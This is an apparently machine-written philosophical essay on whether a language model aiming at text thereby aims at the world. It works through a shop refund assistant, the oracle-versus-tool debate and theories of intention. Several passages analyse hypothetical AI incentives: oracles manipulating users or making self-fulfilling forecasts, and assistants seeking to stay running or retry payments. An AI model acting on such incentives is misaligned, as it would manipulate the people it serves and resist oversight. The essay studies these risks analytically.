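# Is a goal about text already a goal about the world?

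## What is the difference between aiming at text and aiming at the world?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People often describe these programs as having goals, which seem to come in two sorts. A *text goal*, such as writing a sonnet or replying in the right format, is satisfied or not depending only on which string of characters the system emits. A *world goal* is about something the text could bring about, such as a sale, and its satisfaction depends on something other than the text, such as whether money arrives in an account. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, mostly worry about world goals, so they would like to know whether a system can have a text goal without also having a world goal.

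In an Effective Altruism Forum thread titled *How would a language model become goal directed*, a reader asked how a program that outputs predicted text would ever start trying to achieve things. One answer was that the model may imitate an agent. The asker replied that this "implies a jump by the language model from outputting text to having behavior", and that the jump was what needed explaining. In 2026 the asker returned to say that it now seemed "blindingly obvious" how people can repurpose language models as agents, and ordinary product manuals now explain the engineering. It is much less obvious whether a model that makes the jump also changes what it aims at.

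### From scores to a string

The core of a language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A much simpler piece of code, the sampler, then draws one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this loop.

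*The Token Not Taken* (2026) has a toy case with four possible tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. At T = 1 the four probabilities come to about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Lower T to 0.5 and the leading token rises to 87 percent; raise it to 2 and the leader drops to 45. A sampler can also throw out unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Here k = 2 and p = 0.8 leave the same two tokens standing, and after rescaling the leader has 76 percent.

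Strictly speaking, the network outputs probabilities, not strings. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) call the rest "bells and whistles" in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A system that emits strings must therefore include at least the sampler as well as the network, and unless the settings remove all chance, that system can emit different strings from the same starting text.

### From a string to a payment

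What happens to a finished string depends on the *runtime*, the software that samples the model's tokens, reads the resulting text and carries out any commands in it. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a request in an agreed format, other software performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation as more text. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps: the developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools; the model returns a tool call; the application executes the matching code; it sends the output back; and the model returns either a final answer or further calls.

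Whether a model's output is only text or also an action depends on the software that receives it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example of a response that contains a friendly sentence announcing a weather check, followed by a structured request to a weather tool. The runtime displays the sentence and executes the request. A command doesn't need a special format, since a developer can write code that extracts a decision from ordinary prose, though Anthropic advises against this on grounds of tidiness.

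CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already described this arrangement in early 2024. It said that building "scaffolding" software to interpret a model's text as commands was relatively straightforward, though the resulting agents were still too unreliable for most real uses at the time. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this pattern Cartesian agency, in which a core that learned to predict text is joined to an engineered runtime that turns prediction into control. This answers the engineering half of the forum question, since text becomes behaviour through a parser, a program that scans text for commands.

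Suppose an online shop has an assistant built this way, and a customer writes that her parcel never arrived. The runtime shows the assistant's ordinary sentences in a chat window and refunds her when it finds the command `submit_refund()`. OpenAI's guide uses this command as an example and recommends leaving the brackets empty, because the application already has the order number. Since the command doesn't specify the customer or the amount, the same text can refund a kettle in one conversation and a sofa in another.

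The route from model to money looks like this:

network → sampler → string → log → parser → payment → customer

The log is the stored transcript. It also feeds the chat window, so the string reaches the customer by a second, shorter path.

### Training, and what it leaves open

Developers first train the network on a huge body of text. At each position, the network gives probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. A probability of 64 percent gives a loss of about 0.45, and one of 2 percent gives a loss of about 3.9. The procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The text existed before training, so nothing the network outputs can change it.

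In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own strings, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The effects of a string can therefore influence the model's weights. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them, selects for outputs that quietly steer the world. They also see a risk in prediction training, because a network that learns to imitate human writing plausibly learns to imitate human drives.

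Inferring a model's goal directly from its training, with text goals for predictors and world goals for every model trained with reinforcement learning, is too hasty. A reward for correct formatting might produce only a text goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also point out that "reduce training loss" is a very abstract goal to attribute to a model. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but animals don't think about doing so.

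### What it means to ascribe a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. It uses a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right, and the proposed utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The measure is how much better one can predict the mouse's behavior by assuming this goal than by guessing at random, in log-probability. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), one that heads for it 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

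*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts Dennett's view, that predictive usefulness is enough to attribute a goal, with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause action. The paper also warns that because language models learn to mimic people, text that sounds like the pursuit of a goal is poor evidence that the model has one.

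On either view, language models are hard cases. Smith and colleagues observe that we can more or less take a dog's drives for granted and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both are uncertain. The problem is worse for a model that only converses, because it has no strong distinction between action and utterance, so we can't check what it says against what it does. Behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only under assumptions such as full observability and perfectly optimal choice, which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because they see no general way to settle how finely to specify a goal. For example, a mouse might be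 aiming at this piece of cheese or at any cheese, and at eating it or merely having it.

It may be impossible to tell whether a given model's goal is about text or about the world. The two kinds of goal could still be clearly different utility functions. With an invented assistant, we can stipulate the goal and check which kind it is.

### Arrows and worlds

Two tools make the sorting precise. One is the *causal graph*, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to their direct effects, like the chain for the shop. The notation do(a) means setting the output to a by hand and following the arrows from there. Suppose the parser recognises 99 percent of correct commands and the payment service completes 98 percent of the refunds it receives. The chance that the customer gets her money is then 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97 percent, under do(`submit_refund()`), and zero under do("Refund approved"),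 because the parser ignores ordinary prose. If an employee reads the log and honours the promise, the graph needs another arrow. Setting the string also differs from finding it in the log, because a refund command found there is evidence that the customer complained, while one set by hand is no evidence of what came before it.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that, on their measure, a system can never be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. In the shop, if an engineer disconnects the parser and nobody acts on the transcript, the assistant's score for aiming at refunds falls to zero whatever the network computes, because the measure depends partly on how the assistant is connected to the shop.

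The other tool is the *possible world*, a complete way things might be. In one world the assistant emits the refund command and the money arrives. In another it emits the same command and the bank's computers are down. Write s(w) for the string the system emits in world w, and U(w) for the utility of that world. A text goal is then a utility function that obeys the rule

if s(w) = s(w′), then U(w) = U(w′).

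Suppose we sort all worlds into groups (a *partition*) by the string emitted in each. A text goal gives the same number to every world in a group, while a world goal gives different numbers to at least two worlds in the same group.

### Five goals for one assistant

| Goal | What it takes | At first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Reply goal | The assistant emits "Refund approved" in this reply | Text |
| Command goal | The assistant emits a well-formed refund command | Text, but money moves |
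| Refund goal | This customer gets her money | World |
| Copies goal | As many copies of "Refund approved" as possible exist anywhere | World, though it concerns only text |
| Forecast goal | The stated chance that an item sells out today is accurate | Unclear |

As expected, the bank failure makes no difference to the reply goal and ruins the refund goal. The copies goal is about text, but it counts as a world goal because it depends on printers, servers and other people's screens as well as on the assistant's own reply.

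The command goal is harder to classify because the answer depends on what "well-formed" means. If it means belonging to a fixed list of strings, the rule above makes it a text goal. If it means whatever the shop's parser accepts today, it is a world goal, because the same string's utility can change. An engineer can rename the function overnight, and the string that succeeded on Monday fails on Tuesday. The fixed version is still awkward. It is a text goal by definition, yet nearly every success pays somebody as long as the parser is running.

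The forecast goal is also hard to classify. Suppose the assistant states a 70 percent chance that a lamp will sell out, and the shop scores the forecast by the squared gap between the stated chance and the result, counting 1 for a sell-out and 0 otherwise. The penalty is 0.09 if the lamp sells out and 0.49 if it does not. The same string can get two different scores, so by the rule this is a world goal. Yet it seems odd to group it with the refund goal, because the shopkeeper who asks for a forecast is not asking the assistant to sell lamps, and an ideal forecaster does not prefer either result. But the assistant could shrink the error either by stating a better number or by making the shop more predictable, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this concern about an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. If customers can read the forecast,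 it may even help bring about the result it predicts.

### Why the difference seems to matter

An *instrumental incentive* is a reason to influence something because doing so helps to reach a goal. The refund goal gives the assistant many such incentives. If the payment fails, the assistant has reason to try again, to look for another route to the bank, and to keep running until the transfer clears. Bengio and colleagues draw on theoretical work according to which self-preservation and the pursuit of power follow from nearly any goal in a capable enough system, because they are useful for nearly anything. The reply goal looks like an exception, because the assistant can satisfy it at once by writing two words, and more money or computing power would not satisfy it any better after that.

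porby, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, builds a hope for safe AI on this thought in an *FAQ* about "goal agnosticism". The central case is a system whose utility function covers only how it maps inputs to outputs. Such a system has complete control over what it values, porby argues, and so no default incentive to act on anything else. This is a claim about defaults. porby grants that a user can still prompt the system into playing an agent that does have designs on the world.

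Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that is indifferent to the outcomes its predictions cause, and hope to achieve this by never letting those outcomes influence its training. According to *AI Safety* (2026), this kind of design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence to bring about an outcome it prefers. The assistant in the shop most like this predictor is the one with the forecast goal, which counts as a world goal under the rule. Either the rule puts the line between text and world in the wrong place, or that line is not quite the one that matters for safety.

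Some of the alarm may be overdone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the theorems that are supposed to show that AI systems will seek power, and finds no example of a system misreading its goal badly enough to support the catastrophic version of the argument. If that is right, the distinction matters less, but it still matters, because an assistant with the refund goal has a reason to retry a failed payment that an assistant with the reply goal lacks. A more basic objection challenges the distinction itself. An emission, meaning one physical production of a string at a place and time, is an event in the world with its own effects, and the objector infers that a goal about text was always a goal about the world.

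## What does the objection claim, and which parts of it are true?

Written out in full, the objection runs like this.

1. A system can reach a text goal only by emitting a string.
2. Every emission is a physical event.
3. Every emission has effects on other things.
4. To have a goal is to prefer some possible worlds to others, so a text goal is a preference about how the world turns out.
5. Any preference about how the world turns out gives a system reasons to act on the world.
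6. So a text goal gives the same reasons to act on the world as a world goal, and the distinction between them is empty.

This numbered form is a reconstruction. People who write about AI systems that only answer questions have made most of its points since at least 2008, though usually to support other conclusions.

The argument conflates four claims. The *event claim* is that every emission is a physical event, and the *effects claim* is that every emission has effects. The *worlds claim* is that we can write the content of any goal as a set of possible worlds. The *reasons claim* is that a text goal gives a system the same reasons to act on the world as a world goal does. The first three claims are true. The reasons claim doesn't follow from them, and the shop is a counterexample.

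### Events and their effects

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates something close to the event claim with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, pressing buttons and watching a screen. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so her action is "just another fact about the environment". The shop assistant is in Emmy's position, since when it outputs "Refund approved", voltages change in a server's memory and characters appear in a log.

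This is not enough to support the objection. If a goal is "about the world" whenever a physical event satisfies it, then every achievable goal is about the world, including the reply goal and the refund goal. But a world goal, as defined earlier, depends on something *other than* the emitted string. The reply goal doesn't, even though emitting the string is an event in the world.

The effects claim is also true, and it matters more in practice. When a server writes "Refund approved", it gives off a little heat and lengthens a log file. The customer may also stop looking for her parcel, or spend the money she now expects to get back. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions, affect the world because their answers inform users, who then act. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), this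 influence is "the point rather than a bug", since people consult an oracle to be influenced by what they learn.

Text can have very large effects when people act on it. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 post discussed below, contrasted driving directions, which are probably harmless, with complicated plans that people follow without understanding them. Someone who carried out such a plan could cause a disaster without knowing it.

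Still, the effects of an emission depend on the string and its setting, not on why the system chose it, so do(a) can leave the choice out. Suppose one assistant has the reply goal and another has the refund goal, and both write "Refund approved" in the same conversation. In either case, the customer reads the same words and the same employee finds them in the log, so we couldn't tell from the effects which assistant wrote them. An assistant can therefore do damage without aiming at anything beyond its text, for instance by promising a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

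### Goals as sets of worlds

For the worlds claim, we can sort all possible worlds into four kinds, by whether the assistant writes "Refund approved" and whether the customer's money arrives. The reply goal is met in every world where the assistant writes those words, including those where the bank has collapsed. The refund goal is met in every world where the money arrives, including those where the assistant wrote nothing useful and an employee paid the customer by hand. Both goals are met in worlds with the words and the money, and neither is met in worlds without either. In the other two kinds of world, only one of the goals is met.

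A set of worlds can represent a goal that the assistant either reaches or misses. The copies goal can be reached to different degrees, so it needs a utility function, which gives each world a number. A set of worlds is the special case in which every number is 1 or 0. With either representation, the worlds claim holds for both text goals and world goals.

The format does lose some detail. "The customer gets her money" and "the customer gets her money and 7 is prime" are true in the same worlds, though a system might represent them very differently. This loss doesn't help the objector, because the reply goal and the refund goal differ even in this coarse format. Two goals can be written in the same notation and still be different, just as two different numbers can both be written in decimal.

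An objector might say that each world in the reply goal's set is a *whole* world, with all the effects of the emission included, so that a system preferring those worlds must prefer the effects too. But preferring worlds that contain one thing doesn't mean preferring everything else they contain. Every world in which the customer gets her money also contains whatever electricity the bank used to move it, and the refund goal places no value on electricity. (Theories of intention disagree about whether foreseeing an effect can make it part of what one aims at, but the worlds claim alone doesn't settle that.)

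### Which "Refund approved"?

So far, "the string" has meant two different things. A *string type* is a pattern of characters that can occur many times, such as "Refund approved", and it has no location, date or effects. An *emission* is a single occurrence of that pattern, and it has all three. Philosophers, following C. S. Peirce, usually call this the difference between a type and a token, but "token" already has another meaning for language models.

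The effects claim is true of emissions but not of types, so a goal can't be about a type alone. The assistant can't make the pattern "Refund approved" exist any more or less than it already does, so a goal about only the pattern would give the assistant nothing to do. A text goal has to concern some emission, and which emission it concerns matters a great deal.

- If the goal is that *this reply* contains the words, the assistant reaches it by writing them once. This is the reply goal.
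- If the goal is that *somebody, somewhere, at some time* emits the words, then some other shop has almost certainly met it already, and the assistant has no reason to do anything.
- If the goal is that *every reply this assistant gives* contains the words, then switching the assistant off can't spoil it, because an assistant that gives no more replies gives none without the words.
- If the goal is that *as many of its replies as possible* contain the words, the assistant has a reason to keep running and to attract more customers.
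- If the goal is that *as many copies as possible exist anywhere*, it has a reason to acquire printers. This is the copies goal.

The goal about as many of its replies as possible counts against the hope that text goals are safe, because it concerns only the assistant's own output but still rewards staying switched on. Cases like this and the copies goal can make the objection seem somewhat more plausible. Someone who hears "it wants to produce the string" may picture a system filling the world with the string and conclude that the reply goal is dangerous too.

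In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one person feared that an oracle would make self-fulfilling predictions and influence the questions it received later, so as to be right more often. Another replied that the oracle's utility function covers only the current question, so it has no motive to influence later ones. Both can be right, because they describe different goals. An oracle has a reason to influence later questions if its goal is to be accurate over its lifetime, but not if it cares only about the current answer.

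Even "this reply" can be ambiguous. Suppose two servers run identical assistants on the same conversation and the runtime displays whichever reply finishes first. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent with a copy might think it controls both copies or only one, depending on what it counts as itself. You could describe the whole world without identifying which reply is "this" one. Philosophers handle such cases with *centred worlds*, possible worlds with one individual and one time marked. The reply goal is then met in the centred worlds where the marked assistant writes the words. This fixes the worlds claim but doesn't change the difference between the reply goal and the refund goal.

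### Why the reasons claim does not follow

One case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Describing such a case requires a definition of a reason. Here, a goal gives the assistant a reason to influence something if the assistant could change that thing in a way that would raise the goal's *expected utility*, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

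Suppose the parser is out of order this afternoon, so the refund command does nothing. The only way to get the customer her money is a written promise in the log, which an employee honours 30 percent of the time. If the assistant also asks the employee to pay today, the chance rises to 60 percent. Reaching a goal counts as 1 and missing it as 0. Then, for any reply a,

reply goal: expected utility = 1 if a contains "Refund approved", and 0 otherwise

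refund goal: expected utility = P(money arrives | do(a))

| The assistant's reply | Reply goal | Refund goal |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot help" | 0 | 0 |
| "Refund approved" | 1 | 0.30 |
| "Refund approved. Please pay it today" | 1 | 0.60 |

Each reply is a physical event with effects, and each goal corresponds to a set of worlds. But the refund goal gives the assistant a reason, worth 0.30, to try to influence the employee, while the reply goal gives it none. So the event, effects and worlds claims can all be true while the reasons claim is false. Premise 5 fails as the conclusion uses it, because a preference about how the world turns out gives reasons to change the things it depends on, and the reply goal doesn't depend on the employee.

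This result is about the assistant's reasons and does not guarantee safe behavior. The assistant with the reply goal is indifferent between the second and third replies, so it might still add the plea out of a habit of politeness picked up in training. It also has no reason to withhold the promise if it is false and will cost the shop money.

The reply goal may also give the assistant some reasons to act on the world. The assistant has to stay running until it has written both words, and a high temperature setting might make the sampler draw something else. If it could prevent these problems beforehand, the reply goal would give it a reason to do so. A very cautious assistant might also want to check the log afterwards to confirm that the words were sent. These reasons concern whether the words are emitted, so they end once that has happened, apart from any lingering doubt. The refund goal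 gives the assistant similar reasons to stay running, but it also gives reasons to care about the employee and the bank, so the two goals don't give it the same reasons.

### Oracles and tools

The objection's parts come mostly from a long argument about whether an AI system that only answers questions would be safe. *Oracle AI*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for such a system. In 2008 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the proposal in the essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. A supporter of oracles imagines that a machine that only answers questions wouldn't need goals. Yudkowsky replied, in a passage quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn and pick one good answer from an enormous number of possible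 ones.

That reply is about aims, but its claim differs from the objection's. According to that reply, a good answerer must aim at answering, and perhaps at things that help it answer, such as gathering information. The requirement doesn't extend to what people do with the answers. Applied to the shop, it would mean that even the reply goal needs some machinery for choosing words, which is true but doesn't involve the refund.

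Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", which counts answering as an act. They found that even this narrow design raises considerable problems of control. According to the summary in *Oracle AI*, these include physical security, which questions are safe to ask, and the chance that an oracle will manipulate the people who talk to it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the paper for the view that isolating a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its users, as an oracle guarantees little. The misalignment condition matters because a system that already has a world goal can use its answers to pursue it, so isolation that still lets answers out is poor protection. It doesn't follow that being able to answer gives a system a world goal.

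Later in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for making this assumption. He argued that when the institute discussed oracles, it assumed an agent that was either "trapped in a box" or carefully designed to want to give helpful answers. He proposed a *tool* instead, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation and then summarises the result for a person. Neither step of the tool's program is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so in his view it is a category error to say that the tool wants something.

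He also noticed that one influential paper defined AI as a system that tries to accomplish goals by acting in the world. That definition settles the question about text goals in advance.

A commenter on the reposted argument found a gap in the tool's calculation. When the program scores an action, it might ask what would happen if people *carried out* the action, or what would happen if the program *displayed* it. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose the shop uses a tool that recommends either a refund or a replacement parcel, and scores each by how satisfied the customer will be on a scale of ten. A refund gives 8, a replacement 9, and doing nothing 2. Staff follow 90 percent of refund recommendations but only half of the recommendations to send a replacement, because packing a parcel is tedious. Scored by what happens if staff carry it out, the replacement wins by 9 to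 8. Scored by what happens if the screen displays it, the refund wins:

refund: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4

replacement: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5

A tool that scores displays emits only text, but it selects that text for its effect on the staff. The scoring rule is therefore a real route from answering to steering them. A tool that used the other rule would also put its recommendation on the same screen, and that would be just as physical an event.

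Yudkowsky's response to the tool proposal came closer to the objection but didn't fully make it either. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* suggested the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and asked for a proof. Yudkowsky offered the weaker statement that when an advanced AI goes wrong, it mostly makes no difference whether its makers called it a tool or an agent, because the faulty mathematics is the same in both cases. He added that he wasn't claiming there was no difference in safety. The worry applies to Karnofsky's own design. If "summarise this in a user-friendly way" becomes a target for the program to maximise, the target depends on what goes on in the user's head, which makes it a world goal by the definitions used here.

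Others in the debate argued that the distinction wouldn't last in practice. A system administrator described how people tend to let a program that answers questions reliably act on its own answers, since that saves work. This is a good prediction about people, and the history of language models supports it. But if an engineer connects the reply-goal assistant to a payment system, the effect of its words changes, while its goal may stay exactly the same.

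The closest published argument to the objection is probably a passage in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which says that an oracle interacting with a persistent world *is* an agent whose available actions are texts. In effect, this combines the event and effects claims. *From AGI to ASI* also says that an oracle whose only goal is to minimise future prediction error has an incentive to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers, as well as the forecaster's familiar incentive to make the world more predictable. These incentives come from that particular goal, although they sound like the reasons claim. Future prediction error depends on what happens later and on what people ask, neither of which this reply determines. An oracle with the reply goal instead would still be an agent whose actions are texts, but it would have no reason to care about future questions.

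Bengio and colleagues deny that a system that affects the world must be aiming at those effects. They say their indifferent predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers without choosing the answers to bring those effects about. They describe earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed, whereas they would keep their predictor contained while training it. They concede that their guarantees wouldn't stop someone from building the finished predictor into an agent.

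## Does aiming at a string mean aiming at what the string causes?

An objector can accept that the reply goal gives the assistant no reason to influence the employee and still argue that it is a goal about the world. Suppose the shop owes this customer nothing, so that writing "Refund approved" misleads her. Writing those words and misleading her seem to be the same event. If they are, an assistant that aims at that event seems to aim at misleading her, whatever terms its utility function contains. Philosophers have argued about the human version of this puzzle since the 1950s.

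### One pump handle, four descriptions

In G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. The pump refills a house's water supply with poisoned water, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe asked whether he performs four actions or one, and she answered that he performs one. In these circumstances, moving his arm with his fingers round the handle is both operating the pump and poisoning the household (passage quoted in Pfeifer, *Actions and Other Events*, 1989).

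The same action can be intentional under some of these descriptions and not under others. Anscombe asked "Why?" to find out which. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives a sample series of answers: a man is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is replenishing the water supply. A poisoner could add that he is replenishing the supply to poison the people who drink from it. A man who knew nothing about the poison could not give that last answer, even though he moves the handle in the same way and the same people fall ill.

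The two shop assistants differ like these two men. With the refund goal, the answers run from the words to the employee to the customer's money, while with the reply goal they stop at the words. Anscombe also held that nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the other won't happen. If the assistant with the refund goal learns that the parser is off and nobody reads the log, it can't still be writing the words in order to get the customer her money. The assistant with the reply goal can learn the same thing and keep writing.

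### Stretching the description

In 1965 Joel Feinberg pointed out that we can stretch or squeeze our description of what somebody did. He called this the accordion effect. In his example, a man turned a key, opened a door, startled Smith and killed Smith, all with one set of bodily movements. Feinberg's essay was about responsibility, but according to *What is the accordion effect?* (2013), most later scholars have used the idea for a different purpose. Responsibility does seem to stretch this way. We can say that the assistant misled a customer and cost the shop the price of a sofa, even if it aimed at neither.

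Donald Davidson argued in 1971 that the accordion effect changes only how an event is described. The description can include more or fewer of the event's effects, but the event stays the same. On his view, when a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, her killing him is the movement of her hand, described by its result. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do. An event counts as somebody's action if it is intentional under at least one description. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, who is Polonius, so he kills Polonius, though not intentionally under that description.

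The objector's argument can be set beside this example.

1. The assistant aims at writing "Refund approved".
2. Writing "Refund approved" is, on this occasion, misleading the customer.
3. So the assistant aims at misleading the customer.

This inference is invalid because what someone aims at depends on how they describe it. By contrast, if Hamlet stands next to the man behind the curtain, he stands next to Polonius, whether he knows it or not. *Plans and their Accomplishment* (Pruss, 2006) gives an example of how description matters to aims. Marcus kills Cicero to help a writer called Tully, who would then face less competition, but "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for one man. The plan makes sense only if the victim is described as Cicero, so we can't explain what Marcus did without saying how he described his victim.

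### Goldman's separate acts

Alvin Goldman rejected the one-event view in 1970. As Pfeifer explains Goldman's theory, an act is an agent's having a certain property at a certain time. Two acts are the same only if the agent, the property and the time all match. Writing two words and misleading a customer are different properties, so they are different acts even when one assistant does both at once.

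Part of Goldman's case rests on the word "by". John turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light. If the two acts were identical, the relation should run both ways. Pfeifer, who defends the one-event view, doubts that "by" always runs only one way, as Goldman thought. Timing is also a problem for Davidson. Suppose Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. The shooting came twelve hours before the death, but it sounds wrong to say that the killing did.

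Goldman explained how the acts belong together by saying that one act *generates* another. Flipping the switch generates turning on the light because it causes the light to come on. Putting an arm out of a car window generates signalling because a rule makes it count as a signal. Sometimes the circumstances alone are enough. If George has just jumped six feet, jumping six feet three inches generates outjumping George.

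Provided that aims depend on description, the objection fails whether Goldman or Davidson is right about how many acts there were. The objector's second step is false on Goldman's view, and on Davidson's it is true but the third step doesn't follow.

Denying that aims depend on description has strange consequences. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch and unknowingly alerts a prowler. If aims attach to the event itself, he was aiming to alert the prowler. On this view, an officer who torpedoes the wrong ship was aiming at the ship he hit, so it is hard to say what his mistake was, and both shop assistants aim at warming the server room. The view also can't easily explain failed aims. If the bank never pays, the assistant was still aiming at a refund, but there is no refund for its aim to attach to. A follower of Goldman who wanted to rescue the objection would have to say that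 an aim spreads from each act to every act it generates, which again implies that the man was aiming to alert the prowler.

A more moderate objector could count only foreseen effects as intended. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, borrows Jeremy Bentham's term "oblique intention" for effects that someone foresees without wanting them as an end or a means. In this sense, an assistant that has the reply goal and knows about the employee intends the payment.

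But Foot also describes a difference that remains under the wider use of the word. The driver of a runaway tram steers towards one man to avoid hitting five. If the man survives, the driver doesn't then try to kill him. A judge who frames an innocent man to calm a mob needs the man to die, so if the hanging fails, he has to arrange the death some other way. If the employee ignores the promise, the assistant with the reply goal is like the driver, because its goal has still been met, while the assistant with the refund goal is like the judge and has a reason to try again.

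### When the words are the deed

Unlike payment, which comes after the words and needs other people's help, approval seems to need no later event and no one else's help. In lectures from the 1950s, J. L. Austin divided what speakers do into three kinds of act, a division that is now close to canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). Suppose someone says "You can't do that". Uttering those words with their meaning is the *locutionary* act. The protest he makes in saying them is the *illocutionary* act. If he stops the other person by saying them, that is the *perlocutionary* act.

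In the shop, the locutionary act is writing words that mean someone has approved a refund. The illocutionary act is approving it. Reassuring the customer and getting the employee to pay are perlocutionary acts. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, insisted that an illocutionary act is not a consequence of the locutionary one, just as uttering a word is not a consequence of uttering a noise. The words count as an approval because of conventions about who may approve refunds and how. They take effect as naming a ship does. After someone has properly named a ship the *Queen Elizabeth*, calling it the *Generalissimo Stalin* is out of order. Likewise, once an authorised assistant has written "Refund approved", the shop can't properly treat the claim as undecided.

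The objection is most convincing here. The assistant approves the moment it finishes writing, with no chain of causes in between for an engineer to cut. Austin thought a judge could tell from a speaker's words which illocutionary act he had performed, though not what it had achieved. Unlike the text's length, approval is a significant feature, because it changes what the shop owes. So the objector can say that, at least in this case, an assistant that aims at the string is already aiming at something in the world.

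The reply is that the convention depends on circumstances, which can change while the string stays the same.

| What happens | Words written? | Refund approved? | Money arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has authority and the bank is working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant has authority and the bank is down | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shop withdrew the assistant's authority last night | Yes | No | No |
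| A manager approves and pays the refund herself | No | Yes | Yes |

The third row satisfies the reply goal. An assistant that aimed at approving the refund would have failed there, and would have a reason to ask for its authority back. Austin gives similar cases. Actors say words without performing the acts those words normally perform, and someone can read out a Latin sentence without knowing what it means. He also thought that illocutionary acts need *uptake*, meaning roughly that the audience must grasp what the speaker is doing, so a speaker hasn't warned people who didn't hear the warning. If approvals need uptake as well, a reply that the customer never opens doesn't yet approve anything, and an assistant that aims at approving has a reason to make sure she reads it.

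Austin partly supports the objector. *Approve*, *promise*, *apologise* and *warn* name illocutionary acts, even though they sound like requests for text. "Approve her refund" is therefore a world goal, because the same string approves a refund only while the assistant has the authority. A shopkeeper who thinks of that instruction as a harmless text goal has misclassified it. The mistake may go unnoticed for a long time, because aiming at the words and aiming at the approval will lead to the same reply as long as the assistant keeps its authority and customers read their messages.

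### Blowing up the man in the cave

If aims depend so finely on description, an agent can deny having aimed at almost any effect of its actions. This causes trouble for the *doctrine of double effect*, an ethical principle with roots in Thomas Aquinas. It holds that we may sometimes cause a harm we merely foresee, even where it would be wrong to aim at the same harm as an end or a means.

Foot tests the doctrine on a party of cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, the others are trapped behind him with the water rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they use it, then say they never intended to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot finds this ridiculous and expects defenders of the doctrine to agree. But they then have to say how close an effect must be to what someone literally aims at before it counts as part of the aim. Philosophers call this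 the *closeness problem*. The general worry, as Stuchlik (2021) puts it in *The Closeness Problem*, is that intentions are so fine-grained that hardly anyone need ever intend harm. The assistant with the reply goal seems to have the same excuse as the explorers, since it aimed only at producing two words.

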